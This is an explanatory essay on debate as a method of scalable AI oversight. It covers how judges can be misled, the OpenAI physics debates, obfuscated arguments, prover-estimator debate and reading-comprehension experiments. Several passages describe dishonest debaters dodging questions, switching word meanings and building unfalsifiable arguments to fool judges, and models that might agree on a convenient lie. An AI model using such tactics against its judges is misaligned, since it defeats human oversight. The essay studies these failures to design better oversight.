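In indirect justification, the novice watches how the two experts argue, infers which of them knows more, and concludes that this expert is more likely to be right, all without having to assess the content of the arguments. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other offers none. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but Goldman says the pattern is still a reasonable, though not conclusive, sign that the first expert has more information or better methods.

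Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly each expert replies. Fluent answers might show that an expert has already thought about the opponent's points, but he regards fluency as a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide when experts can make a lot of money by having the right one. Training a model to win a judge's approval creates a similarly strong incentive to appear convincing.

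Training could make the better sign unreliable too. An expert can appear to be winning by offering some rebuttal to every point, and a language model can nearly always produce another paragraph. In the quantum computing debate at OpenAI, the dishonest debater still had a defence to offer close to the word limit. When both sides answer every point, the novice has to assess the content of the answers to decide which are good.

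The experts' arguments are only one of the five kinds of evidence that Goldman thinks a novice might use. Another is whether other experts agree. Goldman warns against simply counting them, since a guru with a thousand obedient followers is no more credible than the guru alone. He makes the point with Bayes' rule. Write H for the disputed claim, X for the event that one expert believes it and Y for the event that a second expert does. Learning that both believe H multiplies the odds that it is true by

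[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction is the evidence from the first expert alone, and the second is what the other expert adds. Suppose each expert would believe H with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. One expert's belief then multiplies the odds by four, which takes the novice from 50% to 80%. If the second expert reached the same view independently, the odds multiply by four again, and the probability rises to 94%. But if the second expert always copies the first, the second fraction is 1/1 and the probability stays at 80%. It also stays at 80% if the second expert agrees with the first only 40% of the time, whether H is true or false.

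Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Either way, the novice would need to know how the experts came to agree, which is often hard to find out.

A novice can also look at the experts' credentials, or ask other experts to rate them. Goldman treats this as another form of agreement, because institutions give qualifications to people who have learned what those institutions consider correct.

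Evidence about the experts' interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use this kind of information without knowing any oncology, but it is much less useful when the whole field has the same bias.

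Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Novices can sometimes check it, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can assess later. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If somebody keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that they know something, without learning how they do it. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally have this information about the particular experts they are judging, and calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed".

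### When both experts are the same model

If the two debaters are copies of one AI system, the arguments are the only one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence that can help the judge much in deciding which copy to believe. The copies have the same credentials, the same track record and the same interest in winning. Asking more copies for their opinion may add little, since they are likely to share the debaters' mistakes.

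Even Goldman's indirect route needs changing, because his novice infers from the exchange that one expert knows more than the other, and two copies know the same things. The judge has to reason instead that if one of two equally able debaters keeps getting into difficulty, its answer is probably harder to defend. This inference is better than Goldman's in one respect, because the winner is less likely to have been just the better debater. But the winner may still have had the answer that was easier to defend in front of this particular judge, as the cook does in front of children.

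A developer could also build a track record by holding debates on questions whose answers will become known later and counting how often the winner was right. A good record would be evidence for trusting the procedure, even if no judge could explain why a particular verdict was correct. But it would measure only average accuracy on questions that eventually had answers, and the debaters might have become better at winning since then.

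*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic than Goldman. It agrees that novices have little chance of settling the disputed issue themselves, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. It accepts that his criteria are useful up to a point, but argues that using them to settle a hard case takes expertise too. For example, to discount a group of scientists because their opinions aren't independent, you need to know how people in that field form their opinions. The paper compares novices' attempts to settle such cases to "epistemic trespassing", which means passing judgement on a field outside your competence. It recommends helping people place their trust better instead of trying to improve novices' judgement.

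For debate, this would mean that telling judges what to look for won't help them much on its own. But Goldman and his critic are writing about novices who face human experts and may see very little of the argument. They say less about novices who can keep asking questions while an opponent is ready to expose any evasive answer.

### When people already believe the conclusion

Unlike a lack of knowledge, belief bias is a problem even when everything the judge needs is on the page. For example, it's true that some penguins are good swimmers, but this doesn't follow from the premises that some birds are good swimmers and all penguins are birds. The flaw is easier to see with sparrows in place of penguins.

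Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested people on short arguments of this type in three experiments. Some of the arguments were valid, meaning that the conclusion had to be true if the premises were. Some had conclusions that people would believe anyway. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives these figures for how often people accepted the conclusion:

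| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

In these figures, logic made no difference when people believed the conclusion. When they didn't, they rejected nearly all the invalid arguments, but also more than half of the valid ones. The effect is probably starker here than it usually is. Evans and colleagues report that logic had as large an effect as belief, and Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe the general finding as logic having more effect when conclusions are unbelievable than when they are believable.

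Newstead and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may look at the conclusion first and examine the reasoning only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The first would be worse for debate, because a dishonest debater with a plausible answer would face little scrutiny unless the opponent could get the judge to examine the reasoning. Better instructions might correct the second.

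These arguments are artificial, and a debate judge rarely has to assess a syllogism. But people also seem to judge evidence less critically when it supports what they already think. Carro and colleagues cite a well-known 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing.

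In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured what participants believed about eight claims, then had them rate good and bad arguments about such claims, of the kind people meet on social media. Participants' beliefs affected their ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (2026), Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues found something similar in two experiments with 840 UK adults. People who were favourable towards immigrants rated arguments in favour of immigrants as stronger, and people who were opposed did the reverse, although everyone read the same arguments.

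In a follow-up by Deans-Browne and colleagues, which FORRT's atlas of replications lists as successful, participants again preferred arguments that agreed with their beliefs. But they also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and ones that merely appealed to authority.

Political questions are probably close to the worst case for this bias, because people have firm opinions about them. A judge who has never heard of functors has no opinion about whether the free functor is unique, so the bias should have little effect, but that judge will also struggle to assess the premises. Bias may therefore be the bigger problem on familiar subjects, and ignorance on unfamiliar ones. Some judges will have both problems, such as someone who knows little about vaccines but has strong views about them.

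### Bias without loss of discrimination

Belief might make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Or they might still be able to tell them apart, but demand less from an argument when they believe its conclusion. Dube, Rotello and Heit have argued for the second interpretation using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can discriminate from how willing they are to say yes.

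In this theory, each argument seems more or less strong to the reader. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The reader accepts any argument that seems stronger than some threshold, and a believable conclusion might simply lower that threshold.

The four acceptance rates show why this is hard to settle. Suppose that impressions of an argument's strength follow bell curves, with the same spread for valid and invalid arguments. When the conclusion was unbelievable, people accepted 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones, which implies that the average valid argument seemed about 1.3 standard deviations stronger than the average invalid one. If people only lowered their threshold for believable conclusions, enough to accept 92% of the valid arguments, they would accept about 54% of the invalid ones. They actually accepted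 92%. On these assumptions, the threshold can't be the whole explanation, and people were also worse at spotting bad arguments when the conclusion was believable.

But the spreads may not be equal. If impressions of invalid arguments vary only about 54% as much as impressions of valid ones, a change of threshold alone reproduces all four rates exactly. Researchers can't tell from the acceptance rates alone which assumption is right. They need more detailed data, such as how confident people were in each answer, to work out the shape of the curves.

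Work on everyday arguments hasn't settled the question either. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) used a signal detection analysis and found that people were better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones when they held stronger beliefs about the arguments. The researchers hadn't expected this, and a different analysis of the same ratings didn't show it. They suggest that the models' assumptions may explain why the two analyses differ.

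If Dube, Rotello and Heit are right, part of the sceptics' objection fails. Judges could still tell good arguments from bad ones, as debate requires, and a developer who knew about the bias might be able to correct for it, for example by telling judges to expect surprising answers or by giving more weight to verdicts that go against a judge's initial opinion. Such corrections would be much harder if people couldn't tell the difference.

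A biased threshold can still make a debate judge much less accurate. If a judge's overall impression favours the honest side by one standard deviation on average, the judge picks the true answer 84% of the time when there is no bias. Now suppose the judge also favours whichever answer is more believable by 1.5 standard deviations, which is about how far the threshold moved in the calculation with unequal spreads. The judge is then right 99% of the time when the true answer is the believable one, and 31% of the time when the false answer is. If half the questions are of each kind, accuracy averages 65%, even though the judge discriminates between true and false answers as well as before.

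Hearing both sides doesn't cancel this bias, since whatever makes one answer more believable makes its rival less so. If debaters can choose which answers to defend, training would push them towards believable ones. Developers may need debate most when the truth is surprising, such as when an unsafe AI system looks safe.

People can still change their minds. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, yet accuracy rose after the debate. A strong enough argument can overcome the bias, but honest debaters need stronger arguments when their answers are surprising.

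### When it is reasonable to ignore a good argument

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading an unorthodox account of ancient history and finding it convincing, then finding the rebuttals convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. He argues that someone who knows that false arguments on a subject convince them as much as true ones do may be right to stop changing their mind in response to arguments on that subject, including good ones.

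Someone who judges arguments better than chance can still be wrong more often by believing the convincing ones than by ignoring them all. Suppose you hear an argument for each of 100 surprising claims, of which 10 are true, and you are convinced by the arguments for 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. You will then believe nine true claims and 54 false ones. Counting the true claim you rejected, you will be wrong about 55 claims, compared with only 10 if you had ignored the arguments and rejected every claim.

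Debate is supposed to help by letting an opponent attack the false claims. In this example, if true claims still convince you 90% of the time, the opponent has to reduce how often false claims convince you from 60% to below 10% before you do better by listening. A judge who started with even odds, or who could see clearly where a false argument had gone wrong, would need much less help. But Alexander had already read the other side, and he still ended up agreeing with whichever author he had read last.

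A judge who follows Alexander's advice would be hard to fool and may be behaving sensibly, but would be useless for training. Their verdicts would follow what they believed before the debate, so the developer would reward models for giving answers that people already find plausible.

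## The case that it depends on reducing the dispute to a checkable step

The optimists' best example, the free functor, works because the debaters narrow their dispute to one inference before the judge decides. Some researchers, including two of the three who proposed debate, came to think that the method depends on this narrowing. In their view, an untrained person who reads two long arguments on an unfamiliar subject can't reliably say which is better, but the rules of the debate might reduce the disagreement to something small that the person can check.

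Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example from programming in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The reviewer replies that one step relies on a library (ready-made code from elsewhere) that doesn't behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version number without having read or understood the rest of the code.

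### The physics debates at OpenAI

This position grew out of a failure in the second half of 2019, when a team at OpenAI tried out debates in which people who understood a question argued before judges who didn't. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as finding rules that let a layperson get correct answers from experts.

The team chose puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice weighs the same as the water the cube displaced and fills exactly that space. The team preferred these puzzles to questions about a hidden text because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar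 and confusing concepts. They therefore test the expertise gap, at least on a small scale.

The team dropped a question about slinkies. Videos show clearly what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation for it. The team didn't expect debate to work when the only honest argument is "I don't know why, but I have seen it happen".

The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. They set the target that high because they wanted dishonest debaters to be at an obvious disadvantage, not just a small statistical one. At first, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the researchers planned to show the transcripts to many paid online workers. They worried that these workers would rush, so they brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The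 debates still didn't work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them. This is the team's impression from many trials, not a measured rate, but it counts against the idea that a clever layperson with enough time will see which side is right.

Dishonest debaters often escaped by not answering questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant, asked for an explanation, and added a new question to regain control of the conversation. Judges struggled to keep track of which questions each side had dealt with. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best point.

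The dishonest debater could also take control of the framing by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this account than when they presented their own and made the other side attack it.

### One claim at a time

The team responded with stricter rules. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. The judge decides only the final round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

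Under these rules, a debater can't dodge a point by changing the subject, and both sides can present their own account of the problem. The researchers also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, so that they could look for evidence of a lie. They thought this could be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

But short claims are often ambiguous, and the dishonest side exploited this. In another iceberg debate, it argued that when the air escapes from the berg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Here "its displacement" could mean that of the ice alone or that of the ice and air together. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the berg is one litre of ice, weighing 920 grams, around half a litre of air below the waterline. It displaces 920 millilitres of water, 420 by the ice and 500 by the air. If the air escapes and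 water takes its place, the berg sinks until 920 millilitres of ice are under water. The ice alone now displaces 920 millilitres instead of 420, but the total hasn't changed, so no water spills over.

If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, which makes the claim true. If the honest debater instead denies that the water would spill, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, and an increase in their combined displacement would raise the water. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably in so few words. The judge couldn't just penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters are inevitably ambiguous too.

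The remedy was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Suppose the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, the honest debater can deny that the displacement increases. If its answer varies, the honest debater can show the judge both answers. The judge doesn't see the questioning itself, so it takes up none of the ten minutes.

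Cross-examination suits AI systems because developers can copy them. For people, the team considered having a partner leave the room and later answer the same question after seeing only the early part of the debate, but had not tested this. In the complexity analogy, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class believed to be larger, and it looked promising in several practical examples. Barnes and colleagues worried that training might never settle into a stable strategy, because the rule rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponent while agreeing with their own copies.

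These rules replace a question about buoyancy with a question about whether two answers contradict each other. Most people can answer the second question, though none of the rules improve the judge's understanding of physics.

### Flaws that nobody can find

This works only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. In one exercise, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. If there is no friction, the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument that seemed to favour one pipe, based on Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

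In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano regarded such cases as a general weakness. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

Suppose a false argument has 64 steps, exactly one of them wrong. In each round, the honest debater must say which half of the remaining steps contains the mistake, so after six rounds one step is left for the judge. If the honest debater can only guess, the chance of being right all six times is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. In the other 63 cases, the judge examines a true step, correctly says it is true, and awards the debate to the liar. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 61 of the 64 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

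Judges can't guard against dishonest arguments by rejecting every argument too long to check fully, because honest arguments can be just as long. A dishonest opponent can also always claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The two cases look nearly the same to the judge, since every step that anyone checks in the honest argument turns out to be right, and almost every step does in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano sketched honest arguments for two of their physics answers, and each sketch had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

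Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, so it must have factors, but no known method can factor a number like this in a reasonable time. A liar who says it is prime can divide the possible values of its smallest factor into two ranges and claim that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard while checking the test is comparatively easy.

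The researchers were more worried by a general recipe for making such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way, and so on. Either the debater ends up defending something true, or they collect false claims that the other side has let through and can build on those. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

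They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough that checking steps at random would find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. An expert can often be 90% confident of something from long experience without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This limits the third position even if people check small steps perfectly.

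### A debater who only has to be uncertain

One response is to stop narrowing the dispute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* instead requires the debater defending an answer to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. A person then needs to judge only a fixed number of points, such as a few sentences of a very long contract, however long the argument is. The drawback is the amount of writing. In the programming example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, also removes the second debater, and its method still needs only a few human judgements to catch a false claim.

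Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, which still narrows the dispute to one claim but gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks one claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. The bigger Bob's error, the more Alice gains or loses, depending on whether she was right about its direction.

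Suppose Alice presents the 64-step argument as four claims, each of which divides into four smaller claims and then into four single steps. Bob knows that one step is false but not which. He gives each of the four large claims a probability of 3/4, each smaller claim 15/16 and each single step 63/64. Alice picks a step and says that 63/64 is too low. If the step is true, she gains 1 − 63/64, or 1/64. If it is false, she loses 63/64. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so her average gain is

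(63/64 × 1/64) − (1/64 × 63/64) = 0

If she says Bob's probability is too high, her average gain is also zero. Under the earlier rules, she would have won 63 debates out of 64 with this argument. Now a flaw that neither side can find gains her nothing. She also gets a separate reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely to be right. If Bob knows the answer is false, he will give it a low probability, so she does better by telling the truth.

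Bob can't win by doubting everything. If Alice's argument is sound and he gives one of its final steps a probability of only 1/2, she picks that step, says his probability is too low, and gains half a point when the judge confirms the step. The rules also compare his probabilities from one round to the next, so it counts against him if he calls a claim unlikely and then accepts all of its parts.

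Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always choose probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth well enough to profit on average, using not much more computing power than she does. (In their proof, the cost rises exponentially with the number of claims per round, so that number has to stay small.)

An honest Alice has a harder task when her argument depends on every step. Suppose all 64 steps of an argument are true and Bob gives each one a 99% chance of being true. His error on any single step is tiny, so Alice can gain very little by pointing it out. But 64 1% chances of failure can add up to a 64% chance that the argument fails somewhere, so Bob's estimates are compatible with the conclusion being probably false.

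To rule this out, the protocol needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the individual claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For the chain of 64 steps, ρ is 64. They contrast this with an argument that most published studies support a certain drug, where two thirds of the studies do. The majority would disappear only if a sixth of all the studies were overturned, so ρ is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study therefore means at most a 4% chance that the claim about the majority is wrong.

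If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, she loses. The protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. They suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical proofs and keeping prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

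The protocol may well suit empirical science, but nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have stable arguments. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a judge may still get some of them wrong. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier version defined stability. The theorem describes idealised players, and how to build its rules into the training of real language models is still an open question.

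### What the judge still has to get right

All of these protocols end with a human verdict, and the proofs assume that verdict is correct. This is the "good human input" that the 2025 safety case sketch has to assume. UK AISI compares debate with an imaginary process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge to decide every path. That process would take far too much computation to run, and a protocol like prover-estimator debate is meant to give the same answers with much less. If the judges are consistently wrong in some way, the imaginary process gives false answers, and even a perfect protocol reproduces them.

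A developer has to show that systematic errors are rare. Random errors matter less, because they should cancel out over many rounds of training. UK AISI suggests holding trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but warns that good results there may not carry over to fields without known answers. In those fields, researchers could look for familiar biases but would miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate would have to be. UK AISI expects that showing systematic errors are rare enough will be one of the hardest parts of the whole case. It is tentatively hopeful that better tools, a better choice of judges, or letting debaters block questions on which people tend to be biased would help.

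The iceberg trick also still works in prover-estimator debate. There is no cross-examination, so a dishonest prover can define a term one way for one claim and another way for the next. A judge who sees only one of the claims can't notice the change.

In 2020, Saunders and colleagues tested whether people can judge single steps taken out of a longer argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that judges who each saw only one step could flag some of the invalid arguments, but that their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Breaking an argument into pieces may remove the context that a person needs to judge each piece.

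### How mistakes add up over several checks

Zhang and colleagues replace the perfect judge with one who makes mistakes. They analyse a person questioning a single AI system, with no opponent, and accepting its claim only if it passes a series of checks. Each round has two error rates. One is the chance q that a check passes a false claim even when the person carries it out properly. The other is the chance that the person carries it out wrongly, which is 1 − c if c is the chance of doing it right. In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the person slips, so its chance of passing one check is at most

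1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, so that q = 0.5. One real check that does this tests a claimed product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones. Suppose also that the person does each check correctly 95% of the time and the AI system always supplies what they ask for. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 52.5%. Over several rounds, these chances multiply.

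| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim (at most) | Chance of accepting a true claim (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% |

More checks make it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. With these figures, no number of checks guarantees that both error rates stay at or below 5%. If the person is right 99% of the time instead of 95%, five checks are enough. In the worst case, the method then accepts a false claim 3.3% of the time and a true claim 95.1% of the time.

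The other error rate, the chance of wrongly accepting a false claim, can be much worse. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference timetable that has to satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If just one requirement fails and the organiser checks requirements at random, each check has a 1% chance of landing on the problem. An organiser who carries out checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 of them to reduce the chance of wrongly accepting the timetable to 5%, which is more than three times as many as checking every requirement once.

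This is the obfuscated argument again, and an opponent can help by locating the error. If an honest debater can point to the clash in the timetable, the organiser needs to make only one comparison, and even an organiser who gets that comparison right only 90% of the time will accept the false claim at most 10% of the time. If the debater knows only that there is a clash somewhere, the organiser must check at random again. Narrowing the dispute to a checkable step therefore depends on the debaters' knowledge at least as much as on the judge's skill.

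Nobody has measured these error rates for people doing such reviews. An average from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because the value of c has to hold whatever the AI system says, including when it gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with AI models on both sides, in which the weaker model could ask whatever it liked instead of following fixed checks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of the stronger model's correct answers without change and 15% of the incorrect ones. On a harder set of questions with the same two models, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones. This may be because the weaker model lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only what it partly understood. If so, choosing a useful step to check also takes some expertise, as the sceptics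 would predict.

### Looking for the crux together

Debaters may not need to be opponents if the aim is to find the one point that decides the dispute. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues borrow from human mediation and have two AI models look for the source of their disagreement. In each turn, each model reads the other's argument, identifies the crux (the premise or inference that divides them), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

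The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The weaker models, acting as judges, chose the right answer 62.1% of the time after the collaborative procedure, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two models, 49.2% after a debate, and 19.6% on their own. The collaborative procedure beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and question sets.

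The debates were no more accurate than picking between the two answers at random, which would have given 50% because one answer was always right. Always believing the better model of each pair would have given about 65%, slightly more than the collaboration achieved.

The judges also rarely had to choose between competing answers, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. In one analysis, the judge adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught the error. The result therefore shows that strong models can often settle their differences correctly, but not that a weak judge can check the crux once the models have found it. When the researchers used more capable judges with one of the pairs, debate came out about three points ahead.

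Jiang and colleagues assume that both models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Irving and colleagues designed debate for models that might not, and gave each debater a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Models that work towards agreement have less reason to expose each other's mistakes, so they may never raise a shared mistake, or a lie that suits them both, as a point of dispute for the judge to check.

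## Experiments in which the judge lacks the text

Debate should be most likely to work when the judge lacks only information, because each debater has a reason to reveal the parts of the missing text that help their side. If debate failed even here, it would be unlikely to work on questions that the judge isn't trained to understand. Most experiments on this case use the same set of reading questions.

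### A story that only the debaters have read

Richard Pang and colleagues built the set, called QuALITY, from long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four possible answers. Some readers answered with no time limit, and others had 45 seconds with the story before answering. Debate researchers favour the hard questions, which readers with no time limit got right but most of those with 45 seconds got wrong. They usually keep only the correct answer and the wrong answer that careful readers found most tempting.

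The stories are obscure fiction, so a judge who hasn't read one can hardly guess what happens in it. The researchers know the right answer. Each story is thousands of words long, which gives a dishonest debater plenty of text to search for something that seems to support the wrong answer. In most versions, only the debaters can read the story, but they can show the judge short quotations. Software checks each quotation against the story, so the judge knows it is genuine.

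One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the false one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Both writers quoted the line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer took this as a hint that the masters were bounty hunters. The honest writer said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge without the story can be certain that the ship spoke the line, but no quotation can prove that the other 5,000 words don't mention bounty hunters. The judge has to infer that from the dishonest writer's failure to quote a mention of them.

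### Two studies in which arguments didn't help

The first experiments gave the judge the story too, but not enough time to read it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with up to three quotations and no replies to the opposing writer. A writer earned 10 cents each time a judge chose the answer they defended if it was correct, and 50 cents if it was false, because false answers are harder to defend.

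The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds for each question. They saw the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, but the arguments seemed to add nothing. On the questions where both the hurried and the unhurried readers had found the false answer tempting, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

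In a survey afterwards, workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. Nearly a quarter of the workers had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Judges also tended to choose the answer with more quotations. When the arguments were shown, each extra quotation made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose that answer.

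This was hardly a debate without replies, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round in which writers attacked the opposing argument. They also tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and allowed them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and under the milder of two payment schemes they could expect to earn more by abstaining when they were less than 60% sure.

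With the story and the first quotations, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time and otherwise abstained. With the arguments as well, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. After the counter-arguments and the new quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% without the writers' text, and right 72.2% and wrong 20.7% with it. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, the small disadvantage of seeing the arguments mostly disappeared. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, though with 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

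Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, judging them against the best that anyone could have written, and every type averaged more than seven. At least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked. But the false arguments scored nearly as well as the true ones (7.2 against 7.5), and some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were partly a matter of opinion.

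### People debating until the judge had heard enough

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could ask questions, and gave a probability for each answer before deciding whether to continue. The researchers excluded debate questions that a sentence or two of the story could settle.

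They scored the judges with the formula

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the correct answer scores about −0.25, while one who ends up 90% sure of the false answer scores about −3.4. The formula rewards judges for reporting what they really believe and for not prolonging the debate unnecessarily.

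| Speakers | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

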